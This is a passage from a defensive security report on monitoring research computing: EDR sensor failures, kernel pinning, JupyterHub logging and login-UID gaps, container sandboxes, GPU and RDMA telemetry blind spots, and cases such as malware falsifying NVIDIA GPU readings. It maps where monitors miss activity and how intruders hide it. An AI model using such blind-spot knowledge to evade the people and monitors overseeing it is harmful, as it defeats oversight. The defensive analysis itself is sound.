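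Sensor updates carry risks as well. Petri's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux Bug Disables Threat Protection* reports that Defender could stop working when a machine restarted after an upgrade to certain 2026 versions. The bug affected every supported distribution, and some customers received a faulty version automatically. In July 2026, Microsoft paused a later version because it might not install on some RHEL machines that use a US government cryptography standard (Microsoft, 2026). A group that tests kernel updates on one machine before installing them everywhere should do the same for sensor updates.

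Two sensors on the same machine can also interfere with each other. If two security programs both use fanotify to hold file requests for approval, each can be left waiting for the other. Microsoft doesn't support running Defender alongside other security products based on fanotify, and warns that the combination can hang the system. It makes an exception on RHEL and Fedora for fapolicyd, a tool that allows only approved programs to run. Defender's health report lists any conflicting programs. Administrators can avoid the conflict by setting Defender's antivirus to passive mode, but Defender then no longer blocks malware as programs open it.

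### How much sensors slow research work

Researchers also object that sensors take computing power from their experiments. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra processor time simple eBPF programs use on a 24-core Debian machine. Recording either 50,000 web connections or 50,000 starts of a small program added about 1 to 2 per cent. Recording the creation of 50,000 files added 7 to 13 per cent, depending on the hook type and whether the program also recorded if the operation succeeded.

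Complete monitoring tools do more work than these small programs, so Houssel and colleagues also tested several open-source ones. eAudit recorded 81 kinds of system call and lost no events, with an overhead of 5.9 per cent in the network test and 12 per cent in the file test. SPADE, which uses the kernel's audit system, had an overhead of 13.4 per cent in the process test and lost between 91 and 99 per cent of the expected events across the tests. A low overhead figure means little without the loss rate, because a tool can save time by dropping events.

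*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) measured a monitoring system for AI agents on supercomputers, a setting closer to research computing. Overhead was 0.33 per cent for jobs that mostly calculated and 3.87 per cent for jobs that mostly read and wrote data. In tests that repeated the same system call continuously, opening files took 24 per cent longer and reading them took 28 per cent longer. The paper describes the file figures as upper limits that don't represent the slowdown of a real application.

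Together these results suggest that monitoring adds little time to the GPU calculations of a training run, which need few system calls, and much more to a script that prepares millions of small files. Neither study measured a commercial EDR product during real training. A group can measure this by timing the same job with and without the sensor. If the job is spread over several machines, the group should time the whole run, because a short delay on one machine can hold up the others.

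When a sensor slows a job, administrators often exclude a directory or program from its checks. They need to know exactly what an exclusion covers. Defender's "global exclusions" apply to EDR as well as antivirus, so a rule added to speed up data loading could also remove telemetry that investigators need. Excluding a dataset directory from antivirus scanning alone removes less coverage.

### Holding back kernel updates

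CrowdStrike recommends that customers turn off automatic kernel updates and upgrade only when the sensor supports the new kernel. This practice, known as pinning, is familiar to many GPU users because their graphics drivers must also match the kernel. Pinning prevents an update from putting the sensor into RFM, but it also leaves known security flaws in place.

Those flaws matter most on machines with many users. An intruder with an ordinary account on a shared GPU server may be able to use one to gain administrator rights, then switch off the sensor that the group pinned the kernel to protect. If attackers are already using such a flaw, it is usually better to update at once and accept some days without EDR telemetry. During that time, the group still has the hub, SSH and firewall logs, and it can limit who may log in. Pinning for a short time is easier to justify on a workstation whose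 only user already has administrator rights, because an intruder in that account may not need a kernel flaw. For routine updates, a group can set a deadline for installing the new kernel, even if the vendor still doesn't support it.

Houssel and colleagues note that 5.10 and 5.15 are the only Linux kernels older than 6.0 that still receive long-term support from the kernel's developers, and that support for both ends in December 2026. The deadline mainly affects groups that compile their own kernels from the developers' source code, because distributors such as Red Hat issue their own fixes for older kernels.

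Live patching, which repairs a running kernel without a restart, can shorten the wait for a fix, but it has caused trouble with sensors. Microsoft reports that machines with Oracle Linux 7.9 hang when Ksplice, Oracle's live-patching tool, runs alongside Defender. It suggests stopping Defender, applying the patch and restarting Defender, and considers the exposure minor because patching takes only seconds. Security teams that follow this advice should log each planned stop so that unplanned ones stand out.

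### Ways to restore coverage

The most dependable remedy is a supported image, a ready-made installation whose distribution, kernel, graphics driver and sensor have been tested together. Researchers can still customise their software inside containers or Python environments, because these use the machine's existing kernel, which the sensor already supports. An image doesn't suit people who need to change the kernel or its drivers, and each update requires retesting.

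Houssel and colleagues rate separately compiled kernel modules as the least portable method they examined. Switching Falcon to user mode, which uses eBPF instead, may therefore take a machine out of RFM if its kernel meets the requirements. But the failures on RHEL 9.4 and 9.8 both involved eBPF, so an administrator still has to test user mode on the machine's kernel before relying on it.

Administrators can also use falcon-kernel-check, a CrowdStrike tool that Duke describes, to check whether a version of the sensor supports a kernel before they install that kernel. In Duke's sample output, the tool accepts one Ubuntu kernel from January 7, 2022 and rejects a newer version built a week later. The tool recognizes only the kernels that the sensor supported at release. CrowdStrike can add support later through files that it sends to installed sensors, so the tool may reject a kernel that would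 now work. It also doesn't test for crashes or slowdowns. After an upgrade, an administrator should check the sensor's RFM status, start a harmless program and confirm that the event reaches the central service.

Some machines can't run a sensor at all, or slow down too much with one. UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning* lets owners of high-performance systems in the School of Physical Sciences apply for an exemption, but they must justify it, say how long it will last and propose other safeguards. Exempt machines need manual monitoring and a yearly review, along with protections such as a separate network segment, logging and restricted access. Research use alone doesn't qualify a machine for an exemption, since the policy still requires EDR on stand-alone workstations for data processing.

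Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* relies on similar protections for its research clusters. It requires separate networks for management, computing and storage, and regular review of logs from the login machines and job schedulers. National guidance in the United States also takes performance into account. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 general security controls to high-performance computing for the standards agency NIST.

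Network monitoring is particularly useful for exempt machines because it doesn't depend on their kernels. Equipment at the edge of a network segment can record a large transfer to an unfamiliar address even if the sensor on the machine has failed. It can't show which user on a shared machine was responsible, and it doesn't record local file reads or traffic within the segment. Login and scheduler logs can narrow down who was using the machine, but they contain little about what each person did after logging in.

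None of these safeguards applies to a machine that the security team doesn't know about, so the exemption process has to be workable. Brown, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Report on Secure Computing Standards and Academic Freedom*, describe a process at the University of Colorado Boulder that they consider unworkable. The university set a deadline of June 2024 for installing Defender on all its computers, but by November 2025 it had not defined the criteria for exceptions. Some research groups there run hundreds of computers, sometimes with configurations that change continually, and would need to apply again for each departure from the standard. The faculty group also objects that EDR sends records of the web pages scholars visit to outside companies. Its report argues for changing the policy, so it isn't neutral, but the missing criteria are also a practical security problem. A researcher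 who can neither run the sensor nor get an exemption has a reason not to register the machine, which would then have neither EDR nor the substitute protections.

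## What can be seen inside a shared notebook hub?

Even with a working sensor, defenders of a shared notebook hub can struggle to find out what code ran and who ran it. JupyterHub, the usual software for these hubs, splits its work among several programs, and each keeps a different part of the record. By default, the logs contain a good deal about connections but almost nothing about code. EDR telemetry fills some of that gap, but it often lacks the user's name.

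### JupyterHub's parts and their logs

A browser that connects to JupyterHub first reaches the proxy, which handles encryption and forwards each request. The default proxy's log mostly lists the paths it forwards and the servers behind them. The proxy sends new visitors to the hub, which passes their login details to an authenticator. The authenticator checks the details against another system, such as the machine's own Linux accounts or a university's single sign-on, and returns a username. The hub gives the username to a spawner, which starts a notebook server for that person. JupyterHub's conceptual overview calls this the single-user server. It provides the Jupyter pages in the browser and normally starts one kernel for each open notebook.

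The authenticator and the spawner run inside the hub's process, so their messages go into the hub's log. The single-user server is a separate program, and where its log goes depends on the spawner. A server that runs directly on the hub machine writes to the hub's log. A server run by systemd (the program that manages services on most Linux systems) writes to the system journal, and a server in a container writes to the container platform's log. On a cluster with a job scheduler, the server's log is part of the job output. An organisation that collects only the hub's log may therefore have the logins but none of the notebook servers' records.

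The hub's log may also have no entries while people work. If an administrator runs the proxy separately, users can keep running code while the hub is down. According to HTW Dresden, logging out doesn't stop a user's server either, so a long calculation can continue for days after its owner has left. An investigator needs to know when each server started and stopped, because login and logout times don't show when a user's activity began and ended.

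JupyterHub can write those times as structured events, but it records none until an administrator lists the ones to keep, according to its *Eventlogging and Telemetry*, which covers an older version. Even then, according to JupyterHub, the record is incomplete, because a server that goes down with its machine produces no "stop" event. The username in an event may also differ from the one in the organisation's login system, because the hub converts names to lower case by default and administrators can map one name to another. A search of the central log store may therefore need both forms.

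### What happens to an execute request

When a user opens a notebook, the browser sets up a WebSocket to the single-user server. The code that handles this connection, Jupyter's *websocket.py* (version 2.15.0), checks whether the user may run code and logs "Connecting to kernel" with the kernel's identifier. It does both only once, when the connection opens, and forwards later messages without logging them.

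Notebook kernels communicate over five channels using ZeroMQ, a messaging library, rather than WebSockets. Requests to run code arrive on the "shell" channel, and the kernel publishes output on a broadcast channel called IOPub. The other three carry keyboard input, commands such as shutdown, and a regular check that the connection still works. According to Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols*, the server combines these channels into a single WebSocket for the browser and labels each message with its channel.

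To run a cell, the browser sends an execute request labelled "shell" over the WebSocket. The server signs the request with a key it shares with the kernel and passes it to the kernel's shell channel. The signature shows only that the sender had the key, so it doesn't identify the user. The kernel then reports that it is busy, runs the code, sends back the output and a reply, and reports that it is idle. Under Jupyter's message specification, the kernel also repeats requests on the broadcast channel so that a colleague with the same notebook open can follow along. The proxy, the server and the kernel all handle the cell's text, but by default none of them logs it.

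The standard Python kernel does save the code, in a database called history.sqlite in the user's home directory. A setting in the execute request controls whether a cell is saved, and this setting is normally on. The file can help an investigator, but the user's own account can change or delete it, and it doesn't reach the central log store unless an administrator arranges to collect it.

ZeroMQ messages normally stay on one machine, so a firewall doesn't receive them. Some installations use a gateway to run kernels on a separate machine, so defenders need the process records from that machine and the request log from the notebook server.

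That request log has one line for each web request. In Jupyter's *log.py*, the line contains the status code, request type, path, username, browser's address and time taken. The code removes tokens and other secrets from the path and never logs the request body. In this version, successful requests are logged only at the "debug" level, which servers normally leave off, so a standalone notebook server may write no request line when somebody connects to a kernel. JupyterHub's own version of this code logs successful requests at the normal level. A hub log from 2020 in *Sharing accounts on TLJH*, a thread on the Jupyter forum, includes one such line with the kernel's identifier, the username and the address. An administrator can check whether a hub logs these connections by opening a notebook and looking for a line with status 101, which marks a new WebSocket.

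Notebook servers that researchers start themselves may leave even fewer records. Jupyter's *Configuring Logging* explains that a Jupyter server sends its log to the terminal by default. The log is therefore lost when the terminal closes, unless the user or an administrator redirects it to a file.

On a hub, each request line contains the name of the server's owner in the path and the name of the user who made the request beside the address. These names can differ because hub administrators can open any user's server, according to JupyterHub's *Authenticators*. Code that an administrator runs there will appear in process records under the owner's account. A rule that flags mismatched names would find these visits, including those by an intruder using a stolen administrator login.

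The comparison doesn't help when several people share one account. In the forum thread's log, an account called "product" appears with two different network addresses a few lines apart. The username is correct both times, so the addresses are the only sign that two people may be using the account.

### Terminals in the browser

JupyterLab, the standard Jupyter interface, also offers a terminal. The single-user server starts a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, and relays text between it and the browser over another WebSocket. The user gets much the same access as with SSH, but the connection doesn't go through the SSH server, so that server writes no login record. The session doesn't appear in the machine's list of recent logins either.

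The request log shows that somebody opened a terminal. A 2021 log line in Lightrun's *Invocation of post_start_cmd not part of debug output* contains the terminal's number, the username and the address. The recorded duration, under two milliseconds, can only be the time needed to set up the connection. The line marks the start of the terminal session but doesn't include its length or any of the commands.

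EDR telemetry shows more about what happens in a terminal than in a notebook cell, because most typed commands start a separate program that the sensor can trace back to the notebook server. The sensor misses commands that the shell runs itself, such as `cd`. An alert rule that starts from an SSH login won't cover the terminal, and a rule that treats any shell under a web service as an attack will raise an alert every time a researcher opens a terminal.

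Defenders can close the gap by sending the terminal log lines to the central log store and treating them like SSH logins. Administrators can also switch terminals off, but notebook cells can still run shell commands.

### Why the login UID is missing

On most Linux systems, the pam_loginuid module sets the login UID. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* recommends it for programs through which people or tasks enter the system, such as the SSH server, the graphical login screen and the service for scheduled jobs. The page warns against using the module with sudo or su, which switch accounts, because the login UID would then change to the new account. The module works only when a program opens a PAM session; checking a password through PAM doesn't trigger it.

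By default, JupyterHub checks passwords through PAM but hasn't opened PAM sessions since version 2.2. Most hubs start as a service when the machine boots, before anybody has logged in, so the hub has no login UID to pass on to the notebook servers, kernels and terminals it starts. Audit records of these processes then contain the account that the process ran under, but give the login UID as "unset". An SSH login normally sets the login UID, so the audit records differ between a server that the hub starts directly on its own machine and one that a user starts after logging in with SSH, although JupyterHub's overview says the two are no different.

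The problem is older than JupyterHub's change. Harris (2011), in *user showing up as unset*, asked the Linux audit mailing list about a program that started automatically and let users open a terminal that ran under a particular account but had no login UID. Steve Grubb, who wrote pam_loginuid, had told Harris a day earlier that every service people log in through should use the module.

A hub's processes can also have the wrong login UID. If an administrator logs in over SSH and starts the hub by hand, the hub and every notebook process it starts inherit the administrator's login UID. Audit records would then attribute all users' actions to the administrator. This is worse than a missing value, because an investigator has less reason to question it. Administrators can avoid the problem by having systemd start and restart the hub.

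Turning PAM sessions back on may not restore the login UID. HTW Dresden analysed JupyterHub versions up to 2.1.1, in which sessions were on by default. The logs showed the refusal that pam_loginuid met and an error from systemd's module, which couldn't create a session. The notebook server still started and was usable, but network drives were missing and limits on memory and processor use didn't work as intended. An administrator might notice those problems without realising that the login UID was missing too. HTW Dresden traces the errors to the way JupyterHub uses PAM. A program should check the password and open the session within one PAM transaction, but JupyterHub starts a new transaction for each step and so loses the information that the user has logged in.

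The current documentation still warns that JupyterHub handles sessions incorrectly. The hub turns the option off if any error occurs while opening or closing a session, so it may open no sessions even though its configuration file enables them. When JupyterHub's developers changed the default, they wrote that sessions worked mostly because there was nothing for them to do.

It is also unclear what the audit records would show if pam_loginuid succeeded. The module sets the login UID on the process that opens the session, which here is the hub. Each new notebook server would inherit whatever value the hub held at that moment, so two people who started servers at almost the same time might get each other's login UID. HTW Dresden's analysis doesn't cover this case. An administrator who enables sessions should test with two accounts before relying on the login UID.

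The HTW Dresden author tried to fix the code by using one transaction per server. This worked for a single server, but a second one caused a crash because of a bug in another PAM module, which mounts network drives. Another proposal was to give each session its own helper process, but the author considered this too complex to build. It would probably also suit the login UID better, since each helper could have its own value.

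HTW Dresden suggests that users open a browser terminal and connect to the same machine over SSH if they need their network drives. Commands typed in that SSH session normally do get a login UID. But the SSH log will show the machine's own address as the source, so an investigator still needs the hub's log to find out where the user connected from.

### An example with two users

Suppose Ana and Ben use a hub with JupyterHub's default settings, and each has a Linux account. Ana's notebook server starts at 9:00 and Ben's at 9:30. At 14:10 a Python process opens a file of cloud keys in a shared directory, and an audit rule records it. The record contains Ben's account and an unset login UID.

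The account is enough to identify Ben's server. The request log shows that someone connected to one of Ben's kernels at 14:02, under his username, from an address he had never used. That could be an intruder with Ben's password, or Ben working from a train. The logs don't contain the code that opened the file, but the history file in Ben's home directory may. The investigator would also have to ask Ben whether he made the connection and examine what the process did next.

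Now suppose both users have administrator rights, and the process that opened the file was running as root, the administrator account. If Ben had logged in over SSH, the record would still contain his login UID. On the hub, the record contains root and an unset login UID, whichever user was responsible. The investigator has to trace the process back through its parents until one of them belongs to Ana or Ben. This requires process records from when the notebook kernel started. The kernel may have started days earlier, and the EDR service may no longer have those records.

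In a third version, each user's server runs in a container, and both containers use account number 1000. The audit records for Ana and Ben have the same account number and the same unset login UID. If the sensor recorded a container identifier, the investigator can match it to the hub's record of which container it started for each user. But if the containers are gone and nobody kept a record linking them to users, the investigator can't tell from the process records whether a process ran on Ana's server or Ben's.

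### How spawners change the records

Administrators can choose among many spawners. The table compares four common arrangements, with typical settings.

| How the server runs | Account in process records | What else identifies the user | Address a firewall records | Where the server's log goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local process | The user's own | Parent processes | The hub machine's | Hub log |
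| systemd service | Usually the user's own | Service name | The hub machine's | System journal |
| Kubernetes container | Often one shared account | Container identifier and pod name | Usually the cluster machine's | Kubernetes |
| Batch job | The user's own | Job number | The compute machine's | Job output |

Local processes are the simplest to investigate because there is no container to identify and one sensor on the hub machine covers everybody's code. The hub normally has to run as root to start processes under other people's accounts. A variant called SudoSpawner avoids this by giving the hub's account limited sudo permission to start them.

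With systemd, each notebook server runs as a separate service, and the service's name normally includes the username. Systemd tracks which processes belong to each service, so if the sensor records the service name, defenders can often identify the user even when a process runs as root. Systemd can also open a PAM session for a service, which might provide a login UID without relying on JupyterHub's session code, though an administrator would have to configure and test it.

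Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, puts each user's server in a "pod", a group of one or more containers. A sensor on one of these machines can record processes in every ordinary container on it, because those containers share the machine's Linux kernel. A sensor on the machine that runs the hub may record none of the users' code, which often runs on other machines. To link a process to a person, the sensor has to collect the container's identifier, look up the pod, and match the pod to a hub user. The pod's name normally includes a form of the username.

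The details that link a notebook server to its user don't last long. Many hubs run a service that shuts down idle servers, and Kubernetes may then delete the pod and give its network address to another one. The username, pod name, container identifier, address and start time therefore need to reach the central log store as soon as the server starts. Network records inside the cluster can distinguish pods by address, but traffic to the internet usually carries the cluster machine's address, so many users appear under one address at the organisation's firewall.

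Account numbers can also be misleading, because some containers have their own user namespace, in which the same account has one number inside the container and another on the host. An investigator who searches the host's telemetry for the inside number could find the wrong account or nothing. Adding an SSH server to such a container may not set a login UID, since pam_loginuid can skip that step if the kernel doesn't allow the value to change. A better remedy is to give each user's container a different account number, where the shared storage and software permit it.

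In the batch arrangement, the hub submits a job to a scheduler such as Slurm, which starts the notebook server on a compute machine under the user's account. A sensor on the hub machine would record little beyond the submission, so the compute machines need their own sensors or substitute protections. The scheduler's log records each job's user, machine and times. Jobs running on the same machine share its address. Whether a job's processes have a login UID depends on whether the scheduler opens a PAM session.

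### Stronger sandboxes

An ordinary container offers limited protection because a flaw in the shared Linux kernel could let an intruder take over the host. Some hubs therefore use a stronger sandbox, such as Google's gVisor or the open-source project Kata Containers. Both put another layer between the user's code and the host's kernel, so the host's sensor captures less detail.

The gVisor sandbox handles most of a container's system calls itself. When a notebook cell starts curl inside the sandbox, the host's kernel doesn't start a program called curl. A sensor on the host may record only gVisor's processes and the smaller set of system calls they make. File access, if it is recorded at all, also appears under gVisor's name. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. On the host, most of the activity inside appears as a single virtual machine using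 processor time, storage and the network.

A group that switches to either sandbox could lose most of its process telemetry from notebooks while the host's sensor still reports as healthy. The firewall still records outside connections, and the notebook server still logs requests. To restore the process telemetry, administrators can have gVisor send its own activity records to a monitoring program, or put a sensor inside the virtual machine. They can then repeat the test used after a kernel upgrade, starting the harmless program from a notebook. A sandbox is usually worth this extra work on a hub with many users, because an intruder who breaks out of a container may reach everyone's files.

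### Monitoring built for notebooks

In *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications reported in 2024 that nobody had developed a security monitoring architecture for Jupyter. Cao proposed adding two tools to the main Jupyter project. One would record commands inside the notebook kernel, and the other would watch network traffic for intruders posing as legitimate users. One model for the command recorder was an SSH server that NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, had modified to monitor its users' sessions. Cao also called for a public dataset of Jupyter logs, since researchers can't easily develop detection methods without examples.

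Cao's finding comes from a short workshop paper, and a survey can miss private tools. But Jupyter's code supports the finding, since the default logs don't include the code that users run. In the November 2024 workshop slides, Cao still listed how to make user activity visible as an open question.

Network monitors have since covered part of the proposal for watching traffic. Cao's paper cites early work on WebSocket support in Zeek, and Zeek 6.2 includes that support. When a web connection becomes a WebSocket, Zeek adds an entry to websocket.log. It also generates an event for every completed message, which a script can use to examine the contents. The Open Information Security Foundation's *suricata 8.0.3* (2023), another network monitor, also contains WebSocket code. Both tools are general, so someone would still have to write a script that unpacks Jupyter's messages and picks out the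 execute requests.

The monitor also has to run where it can read the traffic. JupyterHub's proxy decrypts the browser's traffic, so the contents are usually readable between the proxy and the notebook servers. By default, this traffic stays within the hub machine, so the monitor would have to run there too. On a Kubernetes hub, it often crosses the cluster's internal network. A log of these messages would contain any passwords and tokens that users typed into cells, so only a few people should have access to it.

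Many operators rely on simpler signs. People who ran the public notebook service mybinder.org said in another forum thread, *Best practices for monitoring a JupyterHub?*, that they looked for sessions with high processor use. People spend most of their time at a notebook reading and typing, so a session that uses a whole processor for hours is often mining cryptocurrency. The administrator who had asked for advice replied that machine-learning users would produce the same heavy load. Checking process names didn't solve the problem, because miners soon renamed their programs "python".

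Mybinder.org also limited each session's bandwidth and allowed little besides web traffic, git and the file-copying tool rsync. A machine-learning hub could adopt similar limits more easily than a processor threshold. Monitoring processor use would also miss an intruder who only steals credentials, as in the marimo case.

### The San Diego proxy

The San Diego Supercomputer Center instead built a proxy called Satellite for notebooks that users start themselves. It has been in production since fall 2020, and Thomas and colleagues described it in 2025. The center had already ruled out a JupyterHub with root rights on its login machines. It also wanted to move notebooks off those machines, where they took computing power from other users.

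The center had first encouraged users to secure their own notebooks. They could create an encryption certificate, but browsers don't trust self-signed certificates, and an attacker could imitate the notebook using another untrusted certificate. They could also use an SSH tunnel, but some firewalls cut idle connections after a minute or two, and a notebook on a compute machine might need a second tunnel. Thomas and colleagues found that users went back to the easy, insecure method when the secure one was difficult, so Satellite was meant to make the secure method easy.

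The user logs in to the cluster and runs a script. Satellite gives the script a token and a public web address made of random words. The script then submits a batch job that starts the notebook on a compute machine. Once the job is running, it sends the token and the notebook's port number to Satellite, which connects the web address to that machine. The user's browser connects to Satellite over HTTPS and already trusts its certificate. Satellite removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the cluster's time limit for batch jobs.

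Several restrictions make misuse harder. Satellite accepts token requests only from the cluster's internal network and connects only to machines on that network. Each notebook also has its own subdomain, so the browser doesn't share cookies between notebooks.

Thomas and colleagues designed Satellite to protect connections, but it also affects what defenders can record. In the basic arrangement, each notebook has an SSH login and a batch job behind it, so the user's name appears in two logs that many centres already collect. Unlike a JupyterHub path, the web address doesn't contain a username. To trace a suspicious visit, an investigator would have to match the address to a compute machine and port, and then to the job running there. Satellite's own mappings expire, so a centre that copies the design should keep a history of them.

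Traffic between Satellite and the notebooks is unencrypted. The center accepts this because the same internal network already carries users' home directories without encryption. A monitor such as Zeek could read the execute requests, but so could an intruder who gained access to that network. Thomas and colleagues plan to explore encrypting this traffic too, which would protect users but also prevent the monitor from reading the code. The notebook server or kernel could still record it.

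A newer program, galyleo, can start a notebook from a user's laptop without a direct login to the cluster, and the center has been adding the same function to a web portal. In these cases the user may not have logged in over SSH, so investigators have to use the portal's login records instead.

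## What do GPU machines add that ordinary sensors miss?

The Linux kernel takes little part in the calculations on a GPU, so a sensor that relies on the kernel records little of them. Such a sensor also records little of the data that machines in a cluster exchange through network cards that largely bypass the operating system. Clusters usually have a job scheduler too, which starts code on many machines at once. A sensor can record these processes, but the records may lack the name of the person who submitted the job.

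### From a program to the GPU

A program normally uses an NVIDIA GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. CUDA relies on a driver made up of a closed-source library, which runs inside the program's own process, and a second part that runs in the Linux kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that the library handles most requests itself and makes a system call only when it needs the operating system's privileges, for example to map memory.

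Suppose a notebook cell trains a small model. The Python process loads the library, opens the GPU's device files and requests direct access to some of the GPU's control registers from the kernel driver. All of this requires system calls. The library then writes commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's location to a queue, and writes to a register called the doorbell, which prompts the GPU to fetch the commands. All three steps are ordinary memory writes that don't involve the Linux kernel, so a sensor that hooks system calls doesn't record them. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, a single doorbell write started a chain of 2,000 GPU functions (also called kernels).

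A host sensor can record which process opened the GPU, under which account, and which files it read, but not what the GPU calculated. This gap matters little for detecting model theft, because a thief's program still has to open the checkpoint file. It matters more for detecting stolen computing time, because a cryptocurrency miner and a training run could look much the same in telemetry, as a process that opened the GPU and ran for hours.

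Researchers have developed ways to observe more GPU activity, but none is ready for a research group to install as a security sensor. Yan and colleagues captured the commands sent to the GPU, but they had to modify the kernel driver and pause the program at every doorbell write. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends eBPF into the driver and the GPU functions without restarting the application, but it is designed to control resources such as GPU memory rather than to detect intruders. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares physical signals from a running GPU function with a reference recording, and a version with hardware support added 4.6 per cent overhead. This could suit a production service that runs the same functions every day, but a researcher who writes new functions each week has no reference recordings for them.

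An intruder can also take over the host through the GPU and its driver. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers gained administrator rights on a host by corrupting a workstation GPU's memory. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver on September 30, 2026, and rated 63 of them high. Groups that delay driver updates to keep a working setup face the same trade-off as those that pin their kernels.

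### Readings show load, not purpose

NVML, a library that comes with the NVIDIA driver, provides GPU readings such as temperature and power, which the nvidia-smi command displays. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs on each host and adds health checks, diagnostics and accounting. Administrators use these tools to check whether expensive hardware is working properly and in use.

GPU metrics measure activity, and none of them is a security log. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in the last sample period, a second at most, when at least one GPU function was running. Training and cryptocurrency mining can both show 100 per cent utilisation. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) also offers process and job statistics, which can link the load to a process but don't show whether the work was legitimate.

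GPU load readings are more useful when compared with the scheduler's records. High load at three in the morning proves little, because training often runs overnight, but high load on a GPU that the scheduler hasn't assigned to anyone needs an explanation. The opposite mismatch, an assigned GPU with no load, is usually harmless, and NVIDIA found it moderately often on its own research clusters. This comparison only works if the readings are accurate.

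### SANSAR and false readings

The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic's researchers observed in late October 2026. The intruder got in through an exposed job agent for Ray, a system that runs Python programs across many machines. One of the first jobs listed the available GPUs. The intruder later gained administrator rights, set up mining software and falsified the host's GPU readings. Tools such as nvidia-smi then reported 0 per cent utilisation, temperatures of 36 to 46 °C and power use of 100 to 200 watts, whatever the GPUs were doing.

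Comparing these readings with the scheduler's records would have missed a miner on an unassigned GPU, since both would have shown the GPU as idle. Sending the readings to a central dashboard doesn't solve the problem either. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes such readings as "in-band", meaning they come from the GPU driver on the machine itself. An intruder with administrator rights there may be able to change them before they are sent, and the central log store would then hold false values.

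Defenders therefore need a measurement from outside the operating system. Many racks have power strips that measure the electricity each server uses. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that measures power and temperature even when Linux isn't running.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server has eight GPUs that each draw 700 watts while mining, or 5.6 kilowatts in total. If the false readings average 150 watts per GPU, or 1.2 kilowatts in total, the power strip would show about 4.4 kilowatts more than the readings account for. If the scheduler also has no job on that server, somebody should look at it. The difference would be much harder to notice with one busy GPU and a meter that covers a whole rack, so it is worth measuring each server separately. A plug-in power meter can measure a workstation.

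Power use only measures load, and an intruder who mines during someone else's training job may hardly change it. Management systems need protection too. A Linux administrator can often change the management controller's settings from the host, so the power strip is more independent than the controller. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 flaws in NVIDIA's software for managing servers automatically, including a built-in credential rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Keeping such systems on a separate network with separate passwords makes it less likely that someone who takes over a GPU machine can also take over the independent check.

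### A monitoring tool that outsiders could crash

Outsiders may also be able to stop GPU readings without breaking in. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that publishes a machine's GPU readings over the network for a central system to collect. Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found the tool exposed on more than 2,000 servers. Anyone could read details of over 12,000 GPUs from these servers without a password, including how busy each GPU was.

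Lava also found a flaw that lets an outsider use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava warned that the load could also disrupt training on the same server. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on July 28, 2026. Version 4.8.2 fixes it, according to *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026). Lava tested the attack only in a controlled environment and did not show that anyone has used it against a real cluster.

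The cause was a debugging function that anyone could use on about a quarter of the exposed servers. Lava first blamed the operators, then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's official container. A newer configuration file in Chainguard's package makes the function optional and includes instructions for administrators to protect it with a password or encryption.

Even an updated exporter should accept connections only from the organisation's monitoring system. Defenders also need an alert for missing readings, because a chart that stops is easy to overlook. A network fault or a restart could cause a gap, but one that coincides with high power use or an unfamiliar login is worth investigating.

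### Data that moves without the Linux kernel

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read and write a program's memory directly, which saves time when hundreds of GPUs exchange results during training. It requires cards that support it and runs over InfiniBand, a special type of network, or over Ethernet, where it is called RoCE.

*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) divides RDMA operations into control operations and data operations. Control operations create request queues and register the memory that the network card may use. A program can then queue a request and write to the card's doorbell register, and the card moves the data without a system call for each transfer. In some transfers, the remote machine's processor isn't involved, so neither machine's kernel handles the data.

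A sensor that records connections through system calls can therefore miss the transfer entirely. If it collects device-open events, it may record that a process opened the RDMA device during setup, but not how much data moved afterwards. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its security features and access controls. A host firewall that blocks ordinary connections may not stop these transfers.

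On some newer systems, the GPU itself writes the network transfer request and then writes to the network card's "doorbell" to start the transfer. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that the host can't tell these writes from the many other memory operations in a GPU function. Vendors' tools can read the card's traffic counters but can't match the totals to a process. SigmaTrace intercepts the doorbell writes and records the details of each transfer. Its host-side tracing added 1.3 per cent overhead in a test with 128 GPUs and less than 2 per cent with 1,024. It is a performance tool that somebody has to load with the program, so it would help explain a known job but can't be relied on to record an intruder's.

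RDMA usually runs on a cluster's internal network, so someone who wants to take a model out of the organisation still has to send it over an ordinary connection, where a firewall can record the volume. The larger risk is that an intruder copies a checkpoint to another machine in the cluster, perhaps one without a working sensor. Even when a shared file system uses RDMA to fetch data, the local kernel normally handles the request to open the file, so a sensor that collects file opens can still record it.

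### What switches and data processing units record

A network switch can count the traffic on each of its ports without help from the host. On Ethernet, many switches can also export flow records, which contain the addresses at both ends, the times and the amount of data. RoCE traffic can appear in these records too. The records would show that one machine sent 300 gigabytes to another, but not which file or which user sent it.

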